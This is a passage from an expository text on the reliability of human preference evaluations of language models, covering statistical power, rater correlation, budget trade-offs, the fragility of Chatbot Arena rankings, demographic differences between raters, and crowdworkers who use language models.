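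Many evaluations at the time were about this weak. Card and colleagues collected 117 rating-scale comparisons between a new system and its best rival from 41 papers presented at one NLP conference in 2019. Of these experiments, 69% used 100 items or fewer, and 57% collected three ratings per item.

To estimate the power of such designs, the team simulated studies in which raters and items varied as much as in several large public datasets. Under typical conditions, three raters and 100 items gave less than 80% power unless the systems differed by about 0.2 on a 0-to-1 scale, or 0.8 points on a 5-point scale. Even when raters and items varied less, detecting a difference of 0.05 with 100 items took ten or more ratings per item.

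These figures describe what the designs could detect, and they don't show that the published results were wrong. The team also checked whether smaller studies reported larger effects, which is a sign of selective publication. It found a slight trend in that direction, well within the range of chance.

*Repairing the Cracked Foundation* (2022), a survey of evaluation practices, points out that as models improve, their outputs differ less often and more subtly, so raters need to make more judgments to tell the models apart. It also cites an earlier finding that only 23% of papers on text generation reported any statistical analysis of this kind.

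### Judgments from the same rater

Two judgments by one person tend to be more alike than two judgments by different people. A rater who likes long answers will keep choosing the system that writes them. Statisticians measure the cost with the design effect, the factor by which this similarity inflates the variance of an average:

design effect = 1 + (m - 1)ρ

If each rater makes m judgments and the correlation between judgments by the same rater is ρ, the design effect is 1 + (m − 1)ρ. Suppose 40 raters make 100 judgments each and ρ is 0.05. The design effect is then 1 + 99 × 0.05 = 5.95, so the 4,000 judgments carry as much information as about 670 independent ones.

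Even a correlation of 0.05 means that raters' personal win rates for system A have a standard deviation of about 11 percentage points. In an evenly divided population, many raters would choose A only 40% of the time and many others 60%. The value of 0.05 is an assumption, and papers rarely report what is needed to check it. The 4,000 judgments would be equivalent to about 2,010 independent ones if ρ were 0.01, and about 370 if it were 0.1.

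The table shows how the same 4,000 judgments lose value as fewer people make them, with ρ at 0.05.

| Raters × judgments each | Design effect | Worth in independent judgments | Margin of error (95%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 × 1 | 1 | 4,000 | 1.5 points |
| 400 × 10 | 1.45 | 2,759 | 1.9 points |
| 100 × 40 | 2.95 | 1,356 | 2.7 points |
| 40 × 100 | 5.95 | 672 | 3.8 points |
| 10 × 400 | 20.95 | 191 | 7.1 points |

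A team with 40 raters that treated the raters' judgments as independent would report a margin of error of 1.5 points instead of 3.8. If the two systems were equally good, the team would find a significant difference about 42% of the time, rather than the intended 5%.

Each additional judgment from the same raters adds less information than the last. R raters can never supply more information than R/ρ independent judgments, which is 800 for 40 raters when ρ = 0.05. Detecting a 55% win rate takes 783 independent judgments, so 40 raters would each have to make 875 judgments, or 35,000 in total. With 100 raters, 13 judgments each would be enough, or 1,300 in total.

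Panels of model judges have a similar weakness. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* finds that the bottleneck is correlation between the judges, not the method of combining their votes.

A simple safeguard is to calculate one win rate for each rater and treat those 40 numbers as the data. Outsiders can do this only if the released judgments include a code for each rater, and most of the alignment datasets described earlier don't.

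### Three sources of error

The design effect covers raters but not items. If a study reuses the same prompts many times, the choice of prompts matters too. For a reasonably balanced study with N items, R raters and n judgments, the variance of the average judgment is

variance = (item variance)/N + (rater variance)/R + (residual variance)/n

- Item variance is how much the preference of the whole population changes from one item to the next. System A may write better code and worse poems, so a sample heavy in coding prompts favors it.
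- Rater variance is how much raters differ in their average judgment across all items.
- Residual variance is everything else, including momentary inattention and one rater's particular reaction to one item.

A single judgment between evenly matched systems has a variance of 0.25. Suppose, for example, that 0.03 of this comes from items, 0.0125 from raters (the same spread as before) and 0.2075 from the residual.

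| Design | Standard error of the win rate |
|---|---|
| 200 items, 40 raters, 4,000 judgments | 2.3 points |
| The same items and raters, 8,000 judgments | 2.2 points |
| 400 items, 40 raters, 4,000 judgments | 2.1 points |
| 200 items, 80 raters, 4,000 judgments | 1.9 points |
| Unlimited items and judgments, 40 raters | 1.8 points |

In this case, doubling the number of judgments doubles the cost with almost no benefit. The best affordable option is to spread the original 4,000 judgments over twice as many raters.

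More judgments from the same raters can't remove the rater part, because each person's average settles on that person's own win rate. If the 40 raters happen to favor A by 2 points more than the population does, the study's result will settle 2 points too high, and extra judgments will only make the team more confident in it. The formula also assumes that the raters are a random sample of the people the claim is about, so it doesn't cover groups the team never recruited. If the claim concerns only those 40 people, the rater part drops out of the formula.

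There is a partial way around the limit when answers have correct grades. *STABLEVAL* (Bonagiri, Anderias and colleagues, 2026) estimates each rater's habits, such as a tendency to mark half-correct answers as wrong, and adjusts for them. With a majority vote instead, losing one rater can flip every item decided by a single vote, which can change the order of closely matched systems. The paper shows that with enough items, its method gives the same scores whichever raters from the pool took part, provided that its statistical model is correct. The model assumes that every answer has a true grade. A preference for long answers is not an error about a true grade, so the method should help more with factual accuracy than with preferences.

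### Dividing a budget between items and raters

Most teams can afford a fixed number of ratings. With 1,000 ratings, they can have one person rate each of 1,000 items, or 20 people rate each of 50. In *Forest vs Tree*, Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025) simulated thousands of such choices, with budgets of 100 to 50,000 ratings and 1 to 500 raters per item.

Their simulator imitates real datasets, including 107,620 social media comments that people had rated for toxicity and 350 chatbot conversations that 123 people had rated for safety. For each simulated item, it draws the share of people who would choose each label. Human ratings and the outputs of model A come from those same shares, so A imitates the population perfectly. Model B's outputs come from the same shares mixed with noise:

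B's shares = (1 - ε) × people's shares + ε × noise

A good design should detect that A is closer to the human ratings. For every dataset, 1,000 ratings or fewer were enough to detect this on at least one measure of closeness, almost always with more than ten raters per item. An earlier study by the same group, *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024), found that collecting as many as 100 ratings per item can make a result more reproducible than spreading the same budget over more items.

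The best balance of items and raters depends on the measure. In *Building better AI benchmarks* (2026), Korn and Welty explain that more items generally help to match the majority's label, while more raters help to match the whole range of opinion. With one rater per item, a comment that 60% of people find toxic can get the same label as one that everyone finds toxic.

The simulation drew new raters for every item, which favored small studies. Pandita, Welty and colleagues corrected this in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) by resampling real raters and keeping each person's answers together across items. They ran both versions on the chatbot safety data, where all 123 people had rated all 350 conversations.

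With 1,000 ratings, the correction raised the best number of raters per item from 40 to 100 when the metric was how far a model's labels were from the full spread of opinion, so the best design had 10 conversations instead of 25. When the metric was matching the majority's label, the best number stayed at 40, but the evidence at 5,000 ratings was weaker (the p-value rose from 0.019 to 0.045). With a smaller gap between the models (ε of 0.2 instead of 0.3), the simpler version reached significance on majority labels with 25,000 ratings, while the corrected version did not reach it even with 50,000.

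The toxicity data showed a similar increase. The same people had rated all 20 comments in a batch, and keeping those batches together raised the number of ratings needed for majority labels from 500 to 2,500.

The team tested only every twentieth value above 20, up to 100, so the best number could be larger. A more important limitation is that the simulated model B is slightly worse on items of every kind, whereas real systems usually differ a lot on some prompts and hardly at all on others. Ten conversations could easily miss the prompts where the systems differ a lot.

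These studies also measure how well a model's labels match people's, which is a different task from estimating a win rate. For a win rate, if the raters and the number of judgments are fixed, using more items lowers the variance, because the part due to items shrinks and the other two parts stay the same. One judgment per item is therefore best, unless good prompts are scarce or the researchers want to know how much people disagree.

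Real translation data support this. In *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability*, Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2024) had seven professional translators mark errors in the output of 15 English-German systems, and six do the same for 13 English-Chinese systems. For each of 181 documents, three of the translators judged every system's version. The team then drew subsets of the nearly 140,000 ratings to simulate smaller studies with different designs.

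It scored each design by its stable ranking probability, which is the share of pairs of simulated studies with that design in which the ranking is stable. The ranking is stable if the second study keeps the order of every pair of systems that differed significantly in the first, whether or not its own differences are significant. This is a strict standard, because if a study found 80 significant differences and each had an independent 99% chance of keeping its direction, all 80 would do so only 45% of the time.

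Rating more documents once each consistently gave more stable rankings than rating half as many twice. But the largest gain came from having the same rater judge every system's version of a document, which roughly doubled the stability of the German rankings at no extra cost. Otherwise, a lenient rater may happen to receive most of one system's translations and raise its score. Pairwise comparisons avoid this problem because the rater sees both answers, but they don't protect against a rater who consistently likes one system's style.

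How evenly the raters should share the work is less clear. An equal split gave more stable rankings for German, but a very unequal one did so for Chinese. Riley and colleagues recommend an equal split, along with clear guidelines and training to reduce differences between raters.

The simulated studies all draw on the same six or seven professionals, so they can't show how much a ranking would change with an entirely new group. Untrained raters may also be noisy enough to make a second judgment per item worthwhile.

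A pilot study can show which source of error is largest before a team spends most of its budget. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) tested this idea on MMLU, a multiple-choice test for language models, without human raters. Spending the whole budget on new questions reduced error only until the 200 available questions ran out. Under a plan based on a 30-question pilot, later spending went to varying the prompt wording, and at large budgets the error was about half that of the questions-only plan.

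### Removing two votes from Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena has far more votes than any of these studies, but two models can still be almost tied. In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) asked how few votes someone would have to delete to change which model ranks first.

The method estimates how much each vote contributes to the gap between two models' Bradley-Terry scores, because trying every possible set of votes would take far too long. It then deletes the votes that do most to keep the leader ahead and recalculates the scores exactly. Any change it reports is therefore real, but it can miss changes that deleting a different set of votes would produce.

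In a set of 57,477 votes, deleting two (0.003%) was enough to change which model ranked first. The top two models were both preview versions of GPT-4, and in each of the deleted votes the runner-up had lost to a much weaker model. A model's score drops almost twice as much when it loses to one it should beat 95% of the time as when it loses to an equal. Deleting just one vote was enough to swap the models in 10th and 11th place.

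| Ranking | Deletions that change the leader | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 2 of 57,477 | 0.003% |
| NBA basketball teams | 17 of 109,892 | 0.015% |
| Vision Arena (questions about images) | 28 of 29,845 | 0.09% |
| Webdev Arena (web development) | 18 of 10,501 | 0.17% |
| Search Arena (answers using web search) | 61 of 24,469 | 0.25% |
| Men's professional tennis | 6 of 278 | 2.2% |
| MT-bench | 92 of 3,355 | 2.7% |

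MT-bench is a set of 80 questions designed to tell models apart, and its raters were mostly graduate students. Huang, Shen and colleagues suggest that the expert raters and careful questions made its ranking more robust. That is plausible, but MT-bench also compared only six models, so its top models were less likely to be closely matched.

A larger lead makes the top-ranked model harder to displace. When the team removed every Chatbot Arena contest involving the second-placed model, changing the leader took 38 deletions, and without the models in second to fifth place it took 63. Rankings can be fragile even without unreliable judges, as basketball shows, since nobody disputes who won the games. Replacing human judges with models made no consistent difference to how fragile the rankings were.

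### Worst-case removal and sampling error

Testing whether a lead survives deleting the votes that most help the leader is very different from testing whether a new sample of visitors would agree. Suppose A beats B by 5,100 votes to 4,900. The lead is just significant at the 5% level, and deleting 201 of A's wins, or 2% of the votes, reverses it. If A instead wins by 501,000 to 499,000, the lead is exactly as significant, but deleting 2,001 of A's wins, or 0.2% of the votes, reverses it.

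The result of a contest between two systems can be reversed by deleting some of the winner's votes. The share of all votes that must be deleted is almost exactly the winner's lead as a share of all votes, whatever the sample size. Reversing a 53% win rate takes just over 6% of the votes, while reversing an 85% win rate takes just over 70%. Sampling error, however, shrinks as votes accumulate. A huge study can therefore establish a tiny lead beyond reasonable doubt, even though deleting a small share of the votes would reverse it.

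Chatbot Arena's leader was fragile under both worst-case and random deletion. When Huang, Shen and colleagues deleted a random 1% of the votes in each of 100 runs, it kept first place in 77. The leader of every other ranking they tested kept first place in all 100. Random deletion is a lenient test because it keeps 99% of the original votes, and an entirely new sample would vary much more. The website also publishes more cautious ranks based on confidence intervals, in which models with overlapping intervals can share a place. Even in these ranks, 29 worst-case deletions changed which models shared first place.

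A near-tie at the top means that the votes can't establish which of the two models visitors prefer, and a fresh set of votes could easily reverse them. If a company advertises first place on that basis, its lead may be due to chance. The rest of the ranking is still useful, because models far apart in score would mostly keep their order. The tied models may also have different strengths that cancel out in the average, such as coding for one and writing for the other.

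Worst-case deletion matters more when somebody might choose the votes deliberately or when researchers exclude data after seeing it. Huang, Shen and colleagues cite another team's finding that a few hundred rigged votes among 1.7 million could change the top of the Chatbot Arena leaderboard. If a rule that drops 1% of judgments could reverse a result, readers need to know whether the researchers chose the rule before or after seeing the data.

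### When small or noisy data are enough

Small studies can detect large effects. Even the worst design in the earlier table, with 10 raters making 400 judgments each, has a margin of error of about 7 points, which is too small for an 85% win rate to be mistaken for a tie. Riley and colleagues found that many pairs of translation systems differed so much that almost every simulated study detected the difference.

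But this defense requires a large true effect, and a small study can only report the observed one. If A wins 17 of 20 independent comparisons, its observed win rate is also 85%, but its true win rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 62% to 97%. We can be fairly confident that A is better, but not about how much better. If the team ran several such studies and published the best, whether A is better at all is also in doubt.

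Preference training has a different defense, which is that a reward model learns from tens of thousands of comparisons and can average out careless ones. Suppose that 80% of people prefer answer A, but raters press the wrong button 20% of the time. The observed share preferring A is then

0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68

The errors reduce every lead over an even split by 40%, so the preference looks weaker, but its direction is unchanged. The team needs about 2.8 times as many comparisons to measure it equally well.

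In the translation data, raters agreed more on how the systems ranked when their judgments were averaged across documents. For pairs of Chinese raters, the average correlation between rankings was 0.29 on a single document and 0.85 across all the documents they shared. For pairs of German raters, it rose from 0.40 to 0.69, though most of those pairs had fewer documents in common.

Averaging more ratings doesn't remove errors that raters share. If most raters mistake confident answers for correct ones, a reward model trained on more comparisons will learn that mistake more precisely. The peculiarities of a small team don't average out either. About 20 people supplied most of the comparisons for Anthropic's early assistant. If ρ is 0.05, we could learn no more about the general public's average preference from 20 people, however many comparisons they made, than from 400 independent judgments,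 even if the 20 were a random sample of the public.

A large training set also doesn't make the later evaluation more precise. A reward model may have learned a great deal from 60,000 noisy comparisons, while the claim that the resulting system beats its predecessor rests on a few hundred judgments. Detecting a true win rate of 53% takes about 2,180 independent comparisons. At the same ρ, 200 raters could supply that much information with 23 judgments each, but 40 raters could not, however many judgments they made.

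## Whether a different group of raters gives a different answer

A large sample gives a precise result for the population it came from, but the next team may recruit from a different population. Suppose that 60% of one group prefers model A to model B, and 45% of another group does. If the first group makes up a share w of the raters, A's win rate is

0.60w + 0.45(1 - w)

which is above 50% only if w is more than one third. A team that recruits 80% of its raters from the first group will find that A wins 57% of comparisons. A team that recruits 20% from it will find 48%. With one judgment from each of 5,000 raters, both results would be statistically significant, and they would favor different models even though neither team made a mistake.

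In this example, if the groups are equally large, group membership explains only about 2% of the variation between individual judgments, but the mix of groups can determine which model wins. This happens only in close contests, though. If the first group preferred A 85% of the time and the second only 40%, A would win overall as long as the first group supplied more than 22% of the raters.

We can't learn much about whether different raters would give different answers from OpenAI's second group of InstructGPT raters, because OpenAI hired them through the same channels as the first. Several later studies deliberately varied who did the rating.

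### Rankings by region and age

For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) used Prolific, a website for paid research studies, to recruit 1,500 English speakers born in 75 countries. In late 2023, these people chatted with 21 language models on topics they chose and scored up to four models' answers to each opening message. The researchers asked each person for two conversations about anything, two about their values and two about something controversial, so the data probably contain more disagreement than data from ordinary chatbot use would.

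Rankings differed substantially by region. Compared with the overall ranking, a small Llama model fell seven places among raters in Asia, a small Mistral model rose seven places in Africa, and Google's PaLM 2 fell four places in the US. Rankings also differed by topic. Zephyr, an open model, did well in controversial conversations and poorly in unguided ones, while Claude 2 showed the reverse.

Some of the regional shifts are probably due to chance. When Kirk and colleagues repeatedly drew 100 people at random from the whole pool, the results barely separated the top ten models. The UK and US samples included at least 600 of the 1,500 participants, leaving at most 900 for all the other regions. People within one country also disagreed a lot. In the US sample, the most popular model had only a 45% chance of getting someone's highest score when it appeared alongside up to three others.

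The team also simulated what would happen if a sample of raters chose one model for everyone. The population as a whole tended to like the model chosen by 100 American men less than the one chosen by a representative sample of 100 Americans. When 100 white Americans chose, the population as a whole was slightly better off than with a representative sample, but non-white people were worse off.

A larger and more recent comparison, *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026), found that model rankings differed most by age. In it, 23,404 people in the US and UK compared 28 models in conversations of at least three turns. On average, a model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Mistral's Magistral Medium ranked first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and fifth among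 those aged 55 and over. In the UK, it ranked second in the younger group and tenth in the older one. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked first overall and among older people in both countries.

Ranks exaggerate small differences when models are nearly tied, as many of the lower-ranked ones were. But this affects comparisons by ethnicity and politics too, so it doesn't easily explain why age mattered about twice as much. Average shifts in rank also don't measure how much people of the same age disagree. Petrova and colleagues work for Prolific, which supplied the raters and has a commercial interest in showing that the choice of raters matters.

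In both studies, people wrote their own prompts. Older people might prefer a different model because they want different things from the same answer, or because they ask about different things. A study can separate these explanations only if everyone judges the same items.

### The same conversations, rated by everyone

Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues did this for safety in *DICES Dataset* (2023). In the part of the dataset that Pandita and colleagues used for their simulations, 123 Americans each rated the same 350 conversations, in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into saying something harmful. A conversation counted as unsafe for a rater who answered yes to any question about harm, bias, misinformation or similar problems. After the researchers removed 19 raters for poor-quality work, the other 104 rated about 60% of conversations safe and 33% unsafe, and were unsure about the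 rest.

Some conversations appear to divide groups sharply. *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues, 2023) describes one in which a user suggests looking for "the lynching tree" and the chatbot cheerfully offers to wait. 70% of the 23 Black raters called this unsafe, compared with 36% of the 25 white raters. With groups this small, the true gap could be anywhere from about 7 to 60 percentage points, and the researchers picked the example from a large set. A real difference is still easy to believe, given the history of lynching.

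It is less clear how much demographics matter across all the conversations. Homan and colleagues analyzed these ratings together with ratings of another 990 conversations by people in the US and India. A statistical model that used only the identities of the rater and the conversation explained 58.8% of the variation. Adding race, gender, age, education and the phase of data collection raised this to 60.4%.

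The 1.6% figure is too low an estimate of how much variation demographics explain, because the first model already gave each rater a personal baseline, which includes whatever that rater shares with a group. On their own, demographics and phase explained 28.1%, which is too high an estimate for demographics because phase had the largest effect. Different phases used different raters and, in one case, different conversations. The true share is between these figures, and the published results don't narrow it down much.

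Race and gender also had little clear effect separately, but combinations of the two had a clearer one. For example, East Asian women were 53.5% less likely than white men to call a conversation unsafe, while South Asian women were more likely to report a problem. A study that balanced its raters on race and gender separately could still get a mix of these combinations that differs from another study's. Age had a strong effect too, but the paper's text and one of its figure captions give opposite directions for it.

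Other comparisons suggest that how much demographics matter depends on the task. *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (2025) finds a weak demographic signal in the DICES safety ratings, but a strong one in ratings of toxicity, politeness and conversations between doctors and patients. *Wisdom of the LLM Crowd* (2026) reports only weak associations between raters' demographics and how they labeled social media posts about US elections, ranging from 0.07 to 0.17 on a scale from 0 (no association) to 1 (perfect association).

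*Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) found no notable demographic differences among 550 raters, most of them in the US and UK, who chose between two actions in a described situation. The comparison used how often each group chose actions showing a particular trait, averaged over many situations, so two groups with the same average could still disagree about individual situations.

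*Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of research on disagreement between raters, also concludes that demographics matter less for tasks with little social content, and warns against predicting individuals' ratings from their group. A team that reruns a study with the same age and gender mix may therefore not match the original raters' opinions, especially if it recruits only a few dozen people.

### Differences within countries and between them

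The best evidence that individuals can differ more than nations comes from a Meta study, *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025). It surveyed nationally representative samples of 3,000 people each in the US, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 of 60 everyday requests, such as help with a wedding toast, and chose among four answers in a local language.

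For most requests, the four answers varied along one of two dimensions from the World Values Survey: from traditional to secular values, or from a concern with security to a concern with self-expression. Two answers took opposite ends of the dimension, one was balanced, and the fourth was a Llama model's default answer. Zhang and colleagues scored each person's choices from 0 to 1 along each dimension. The distributions of scores looked much the same in all five countries, and people within each country varied widely.

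The similarity between countries is the more reliable part of this result, because each country's average draws on 3,000 people. An individual's score depends on only about seven requests per dimension, or fewer, since the main analysis left out cases where the person chose the default answer. Someone who picked at random among the other three answers could score anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.8, so some of the variation within countries is noise rather than stable differences in values. The similarity between countries might not extend to political questions, where countries' values could matter more than they do for a wedding toast.

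The survey also shows a problem with testing whether a finding holds across rater pools. When the researchers sampled four answers from one model in the usual way, only 15% of the sets, on average, contained an answer with traditional values. If all the answers express similar values, two pools of raters with different values could give the same win rate even though they would have disagreed about a wider range of answers.

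Asking a model for four answers that reflect diverse values raised the figure from 15% to 60%. Zhang and colleagues used this method to build Community Alignment, a separate dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 raters in the same five countries. At least ten people judged the answers to each of 2,582 prompts, so others can check how much raters disagree about the same answers.

Differences between raters can carry over into trained models. Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, collected ratings of gender-related answers from 1,095 people in the US and Germany. Men found the answers less toxic than women did, and conservatives found them more emotionally aware than liberals did. But agreement within each group was also low, at 0.33 to 0.44 on a scale where 0 means chance-level agreement.

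The team trained each model on ratings from a single group. Models trained on ratings from liberal, white and female raters improved by 3.4 to 5.0 percentage points more than those trained on ratings from conservative, Black and male raters, respectively. The team measured toxicity for the gender comparison and emotional awareness for the other two. The way the team combined ratings mattered more. Keeping every rating reduced toxicity about 53% more than taking a majority vote. A rerun that recruited the same kinds of people could therefore produce a noticeably different model if it handled their disagreements differently.

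### Experts, students and crowdworkers

When experts and crowdworkers disagree, one group may be more accurate, or the two may want different things. A team can treat one group's answers as the standard only if that group is more accurate.

*Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026) compared two groups of raters on a skill, deciding whether "they" in a sentence means one person or several. Local students were right 80.8% of the time, and crowdworkers who described themselves as experts in English were right 68.5% of the time, but the pilot was too small for this difference to be statistically significant. The researchers had also discarded 23 of the 41 crowdworkers for inattention and poor answers, which raised the cost of 100 usable crowdworker judgments from $41 to $93, compared with $69 for the students. When a task tests a skill like this, a team can measure each group's accuracy and use the better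 group.

Experts and general readers reached opposite verdicts in a preregistered study of literary writing. Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, asked writers with graduate training and several AI models to imitate 50 well-known authors in passages of up to 450 words. Then 28 trained writers and 516 college-educated general readers compared human and AI passages without knowing which were AI-written. The AI passages came from models given only instructions and examples in one condition, and from ChatGPT trained further on an author's complete works in the other.

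| AI passages compared with human ones | AI win rate, trained writers | AI win rate, general readers |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions only, closeness to the author's style | 29% | 51% |
| Instructions only, writing quality | 27% | 57% |
| Further training, closeness to the author's style | 74% | 80% |
| Further training, writing quality | 58% | 70% |

The win rates in the first two rows are calculated from the paper's odds ratios. The ratios look more extreme because they divide the odds of choosing the AI passage by the odds of choosing the human one, which squares the ordinary odds. For example, a 57% win rate corresponds to an odds ratio of about 1.8.

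When the AI was given only instructions, a mixed pool of raters would prefer its passages for writing quality only if general readers made up more than about three-quarters of the pool. The further training had such a large effect that both groups then preferred the AI passages, so almost any mix of the two would give the same result, although the size of the preference would change.

Closeness to an author's style can be checked to some extent against the author's own books, so the trained writers may simply have recognized it better. For writing quality, it's hard to say that either group was wrong. The trained writers agreed with each other much more than the general readers did (0.41 compared with 0.08, where 0 is chance), but people with similar training may share a taste as well as a skill. The trained writers had also written the human passages, though nobody judged their own. They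 tended to reject passages that AI-detection software flagged, partly because of clichés, while general readers didn't mind them. How much a cliché should count against a passage is a matter of taste, even though noticing one takes skill.

According to *The Reader is the Metric* (2025), differences between groups of readers help explain why published studies of AI fiction conflict. The paper finds two main types of reader. One type, largely lay readers, gives more weight to readability and rich language, while the other, mostly experts, gives more weight to the development of themes and to expressive style. Studies that recruited different types could therefore reach opposite conclusions about similar stories, even if neither result was due to chance.

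Raters can differ on safety because of their skill or their values. Aroyo and colleagues compared the crowd's majority vote on the 350 conversations with labels from in-house specialists, who write guidelines for raters. The two disagreed on 34% of the conversations. The specialists chose unsafe and the crowd chose safe on 30% of all conversations, and the reverse happened on 4%. The specialists may have had a stricter standard, or the crowd may have missed problems while working through a long list of questions.

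The specialists' labels are the reference for checking whether a chatbot breaks its developer's policy, and by that standard the crowd was far too lenient. The crowd's answers are better evidence of what the public considers harmful. A useful experiment would be to explain the specialists' reasons to ordinary raters and ask them again. This should remove most of the disagreement caused by differences in skill and leave the disagreement caused by differences in values.

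### Raters who use language models

The pool can also change while the recruiting website, the pay and the instructions stay the same. Since the release of ChatGPT, online raters have been able to hand their work to a language model. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2023 estimate by Veselovsky and colleagues that 30–40% of crowdworkers used language models to produce text. It also cites a 2025 study by Zhang and colleagues (not the Meta team), in which 34% of Prolific participants said they used such models for open-ended questions.

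Velutharambath and colleagues surveyed 155 researchers between August 2025 and March 2026. Of the 100 who had collected written answers from crowdworkers, 44 had seen answers they believed came from a language model. The figure was 60% among those with more than five years' experience, so less experienced researchers may be missing some cases. But researchers who had run into the problem may have been more likely to respond. Nine of the 155 respondents said they had used AI to fill in parts of the survey.

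None of these figures covers pairwise comparisons. Raters have less to gain from using a language model when they only have to click on an answer than when they have to write a paragraph, so the rate of use could easily be much lower than for written answers. But reading two long answers carefully is tedious, which still gives raters a reason to use one. This would also be harder to detect, because a click has no writing style to examine.

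A moderate rate would be enough to change a result. Suppose that 48% of people prefer A, but 30% of the raters pass each comparison to a model that chooses A 80% of the time. The study will report a win rate of

0.7 × 48 + 0.3 × 80 = 57.6%

for an answer that most people like less. If those raters all use the same model, they will also agree with each other unusually often, so the study's inter-rater agreement may look better than it would have with people alone.

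Older studies are harder to repeat now that raters may use language models to do the task. If a team reruns a 2019 evaluation today and gets a different result, the original may have been wrong, people's tastes may have changed after years of using chatbots, or some of the new raters may have used a model. Even if the results match, a model's choices could hide a real change in people's preferences. The team could have a smaller group judge the same items under supervision, without access to a model. If the supervised and online groups disagree, the online result is suspect, though other differences between the groups could also explain the disagreement.

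Two teams could start with the same raw data and end up with different sets of raters, because researchers filter out suspicious raters in different ways. Of the 44 researchers who had noticed AI-written answers, 57% excluded them, 27% kept them with a label, and 14% kept them without any special treatment (some had done more than one). Most relied on signs such as writing style and unusually fast work, and only five used detection software, which is itself unreliable. The safest course is to set the exclusion rule before collecting data and report the result with and without the excluded raters.

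### Failed replication or a narrower finding

Suppose an original study found that raters preferred A, and a rerun with a different pool finds that the new raters don't. One view is that the finding has failed to replicate. The paper claimed that people prefer A, and other people didn't. If researchers can reply that the finding was true of their own raters, they can dismiss any contrary evidence. The other view is that the finding is true of a narrower population. An evaluation by young Americans can be sound, and asking retired people in Britain doesn't test it.

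Whether a different result from new raters counts against a finding depends partly on how the original claim was worded. If a paper says only that "humans prefer" its model, a contrary result from another reasonable pool of raters counts against that claim, even if the original raters would choose the model again. If the paper names a population, only a rerun with that population can refute the claim. In either case, researchers who say the finding still holds for a narrower group should have to show that it does.

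They can do so by reweighting the rerun. In the example at the start, the original study drew 80% of its raters from the first group and found a win rate of 57%. Suppose a rerun draws only 30% from that group. It could get almost the same overall result in two very different ways:

| Rerun | First group | Second group | Overall win rate | Reweighted to the original mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preferences differ by group | 60% | 45% | 49.5% | 57.0% |
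| Groups hardly differ | 51% | 49% | 49.6% | 50.6% |

In the first case, the original result reappears when the mix of raters matches the original study's, so the finding is real but limited. In the second, even the group that supplied most of the original raters shows almost no preference, so the finding has failed to replicate. With 1,000 independent raters, the margin of error is about 3 points for the overall win rate but about 4.5 for the reweighted figure, because only 300 of the raters come from the group that now counts most. Petrova and colleagues used the same principle to weight their raters to census data.

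Reweighting works only if the groups capture whatever made the pools differ. If the original raters were unusually fond of long answers, matching their ages won't reproduce that preference. With only 40 raters in each study, the two pools may also differ just because of who happened to sign up.

Searching for a group of raters that reproduces the finding is also risky, because a team that tests enough groups will probably find a significant preference in one of them by chance. The team should therefore choose the group based on the original paper or a prediction made before the rerun.

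Readers can apply this test only if both studies publish the right details. Each paper should state the population its claim covers, where and when it recruited raters, how it screened them, and whether they were allowed to use AI. It should give win rates for a few groups chosen in advance, with their margins of error. It should also release individual judgments, with a code and basic demographics for each rater, so others can try different weights. Kirk and colleagues released individual ratings linked to detailed pseudonymous profiles, and acknowledge some privacy risk. Releasing broad age bands and regions instead would reduce the risk and still allow most reweighting.

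## Asking the same raters again, or in a different way

A preference can be hard to reproduce because different people want different things, or because the same person answers differently on different days. Agreement between raters can't separate these causes. If 60% of judgments favor answer A, two random raters will agree 52% of the time, whether 60% of people always choose A and the rest never do, or everyone is nearly indifferent and picks A 60% of the time. Asking the same people again can separate the causes, because people with fixed preferences will always repeat their choice, while nearly indifferent people will repeat theirs only 52% of the time.

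Raters can also agree with each other while changing their own minds. For *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025), two raters scored how subjective a set of texts was and later scored some of them again. Their second scores correlated at 0.678 with each other, but at only 0.579 and 0.419 with their own first scores. The second round alone would show decent agreement but not how much both raters had changed their scores.

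### Random slips and slips with a direction

Suppose that each rater has a stable preference but reports the wrong one with probability e. A rater repeats a choice by being right both times or wrong both times, so

repeat rate = (1 - e)² + e²

If raters repeat their choices 80% of the time, e is 11.3%. A true preference of 60% then appears as

0.6 × 0.887 + 0.4 × 0.113 = 57.7%

The lead over an even split shrinks by almost a quarter, but random slips can't reverse it.

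Rater errors that consistently favor one system can make raters seem to prefer it when they don't. Suppose raters can't decide in 20% of comparisons and click the answer on the left, and in the other 80% they split evenly between two systems. If system A is always on the left, it wins 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 60% of comparisons. Showing the answers in random order brings the win rate back to 50%, because the habit then helps each system equally often.

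Undecided raters who habitually click left would do so both times if a question were repeated in the same layout, so the repeat would not reveal the habit. If the team swaps the two answers, those raters still click left but select the other answer, and the repeat rate falls to 80%. Researchers should therefore swap the answers when they repeat a comparison.

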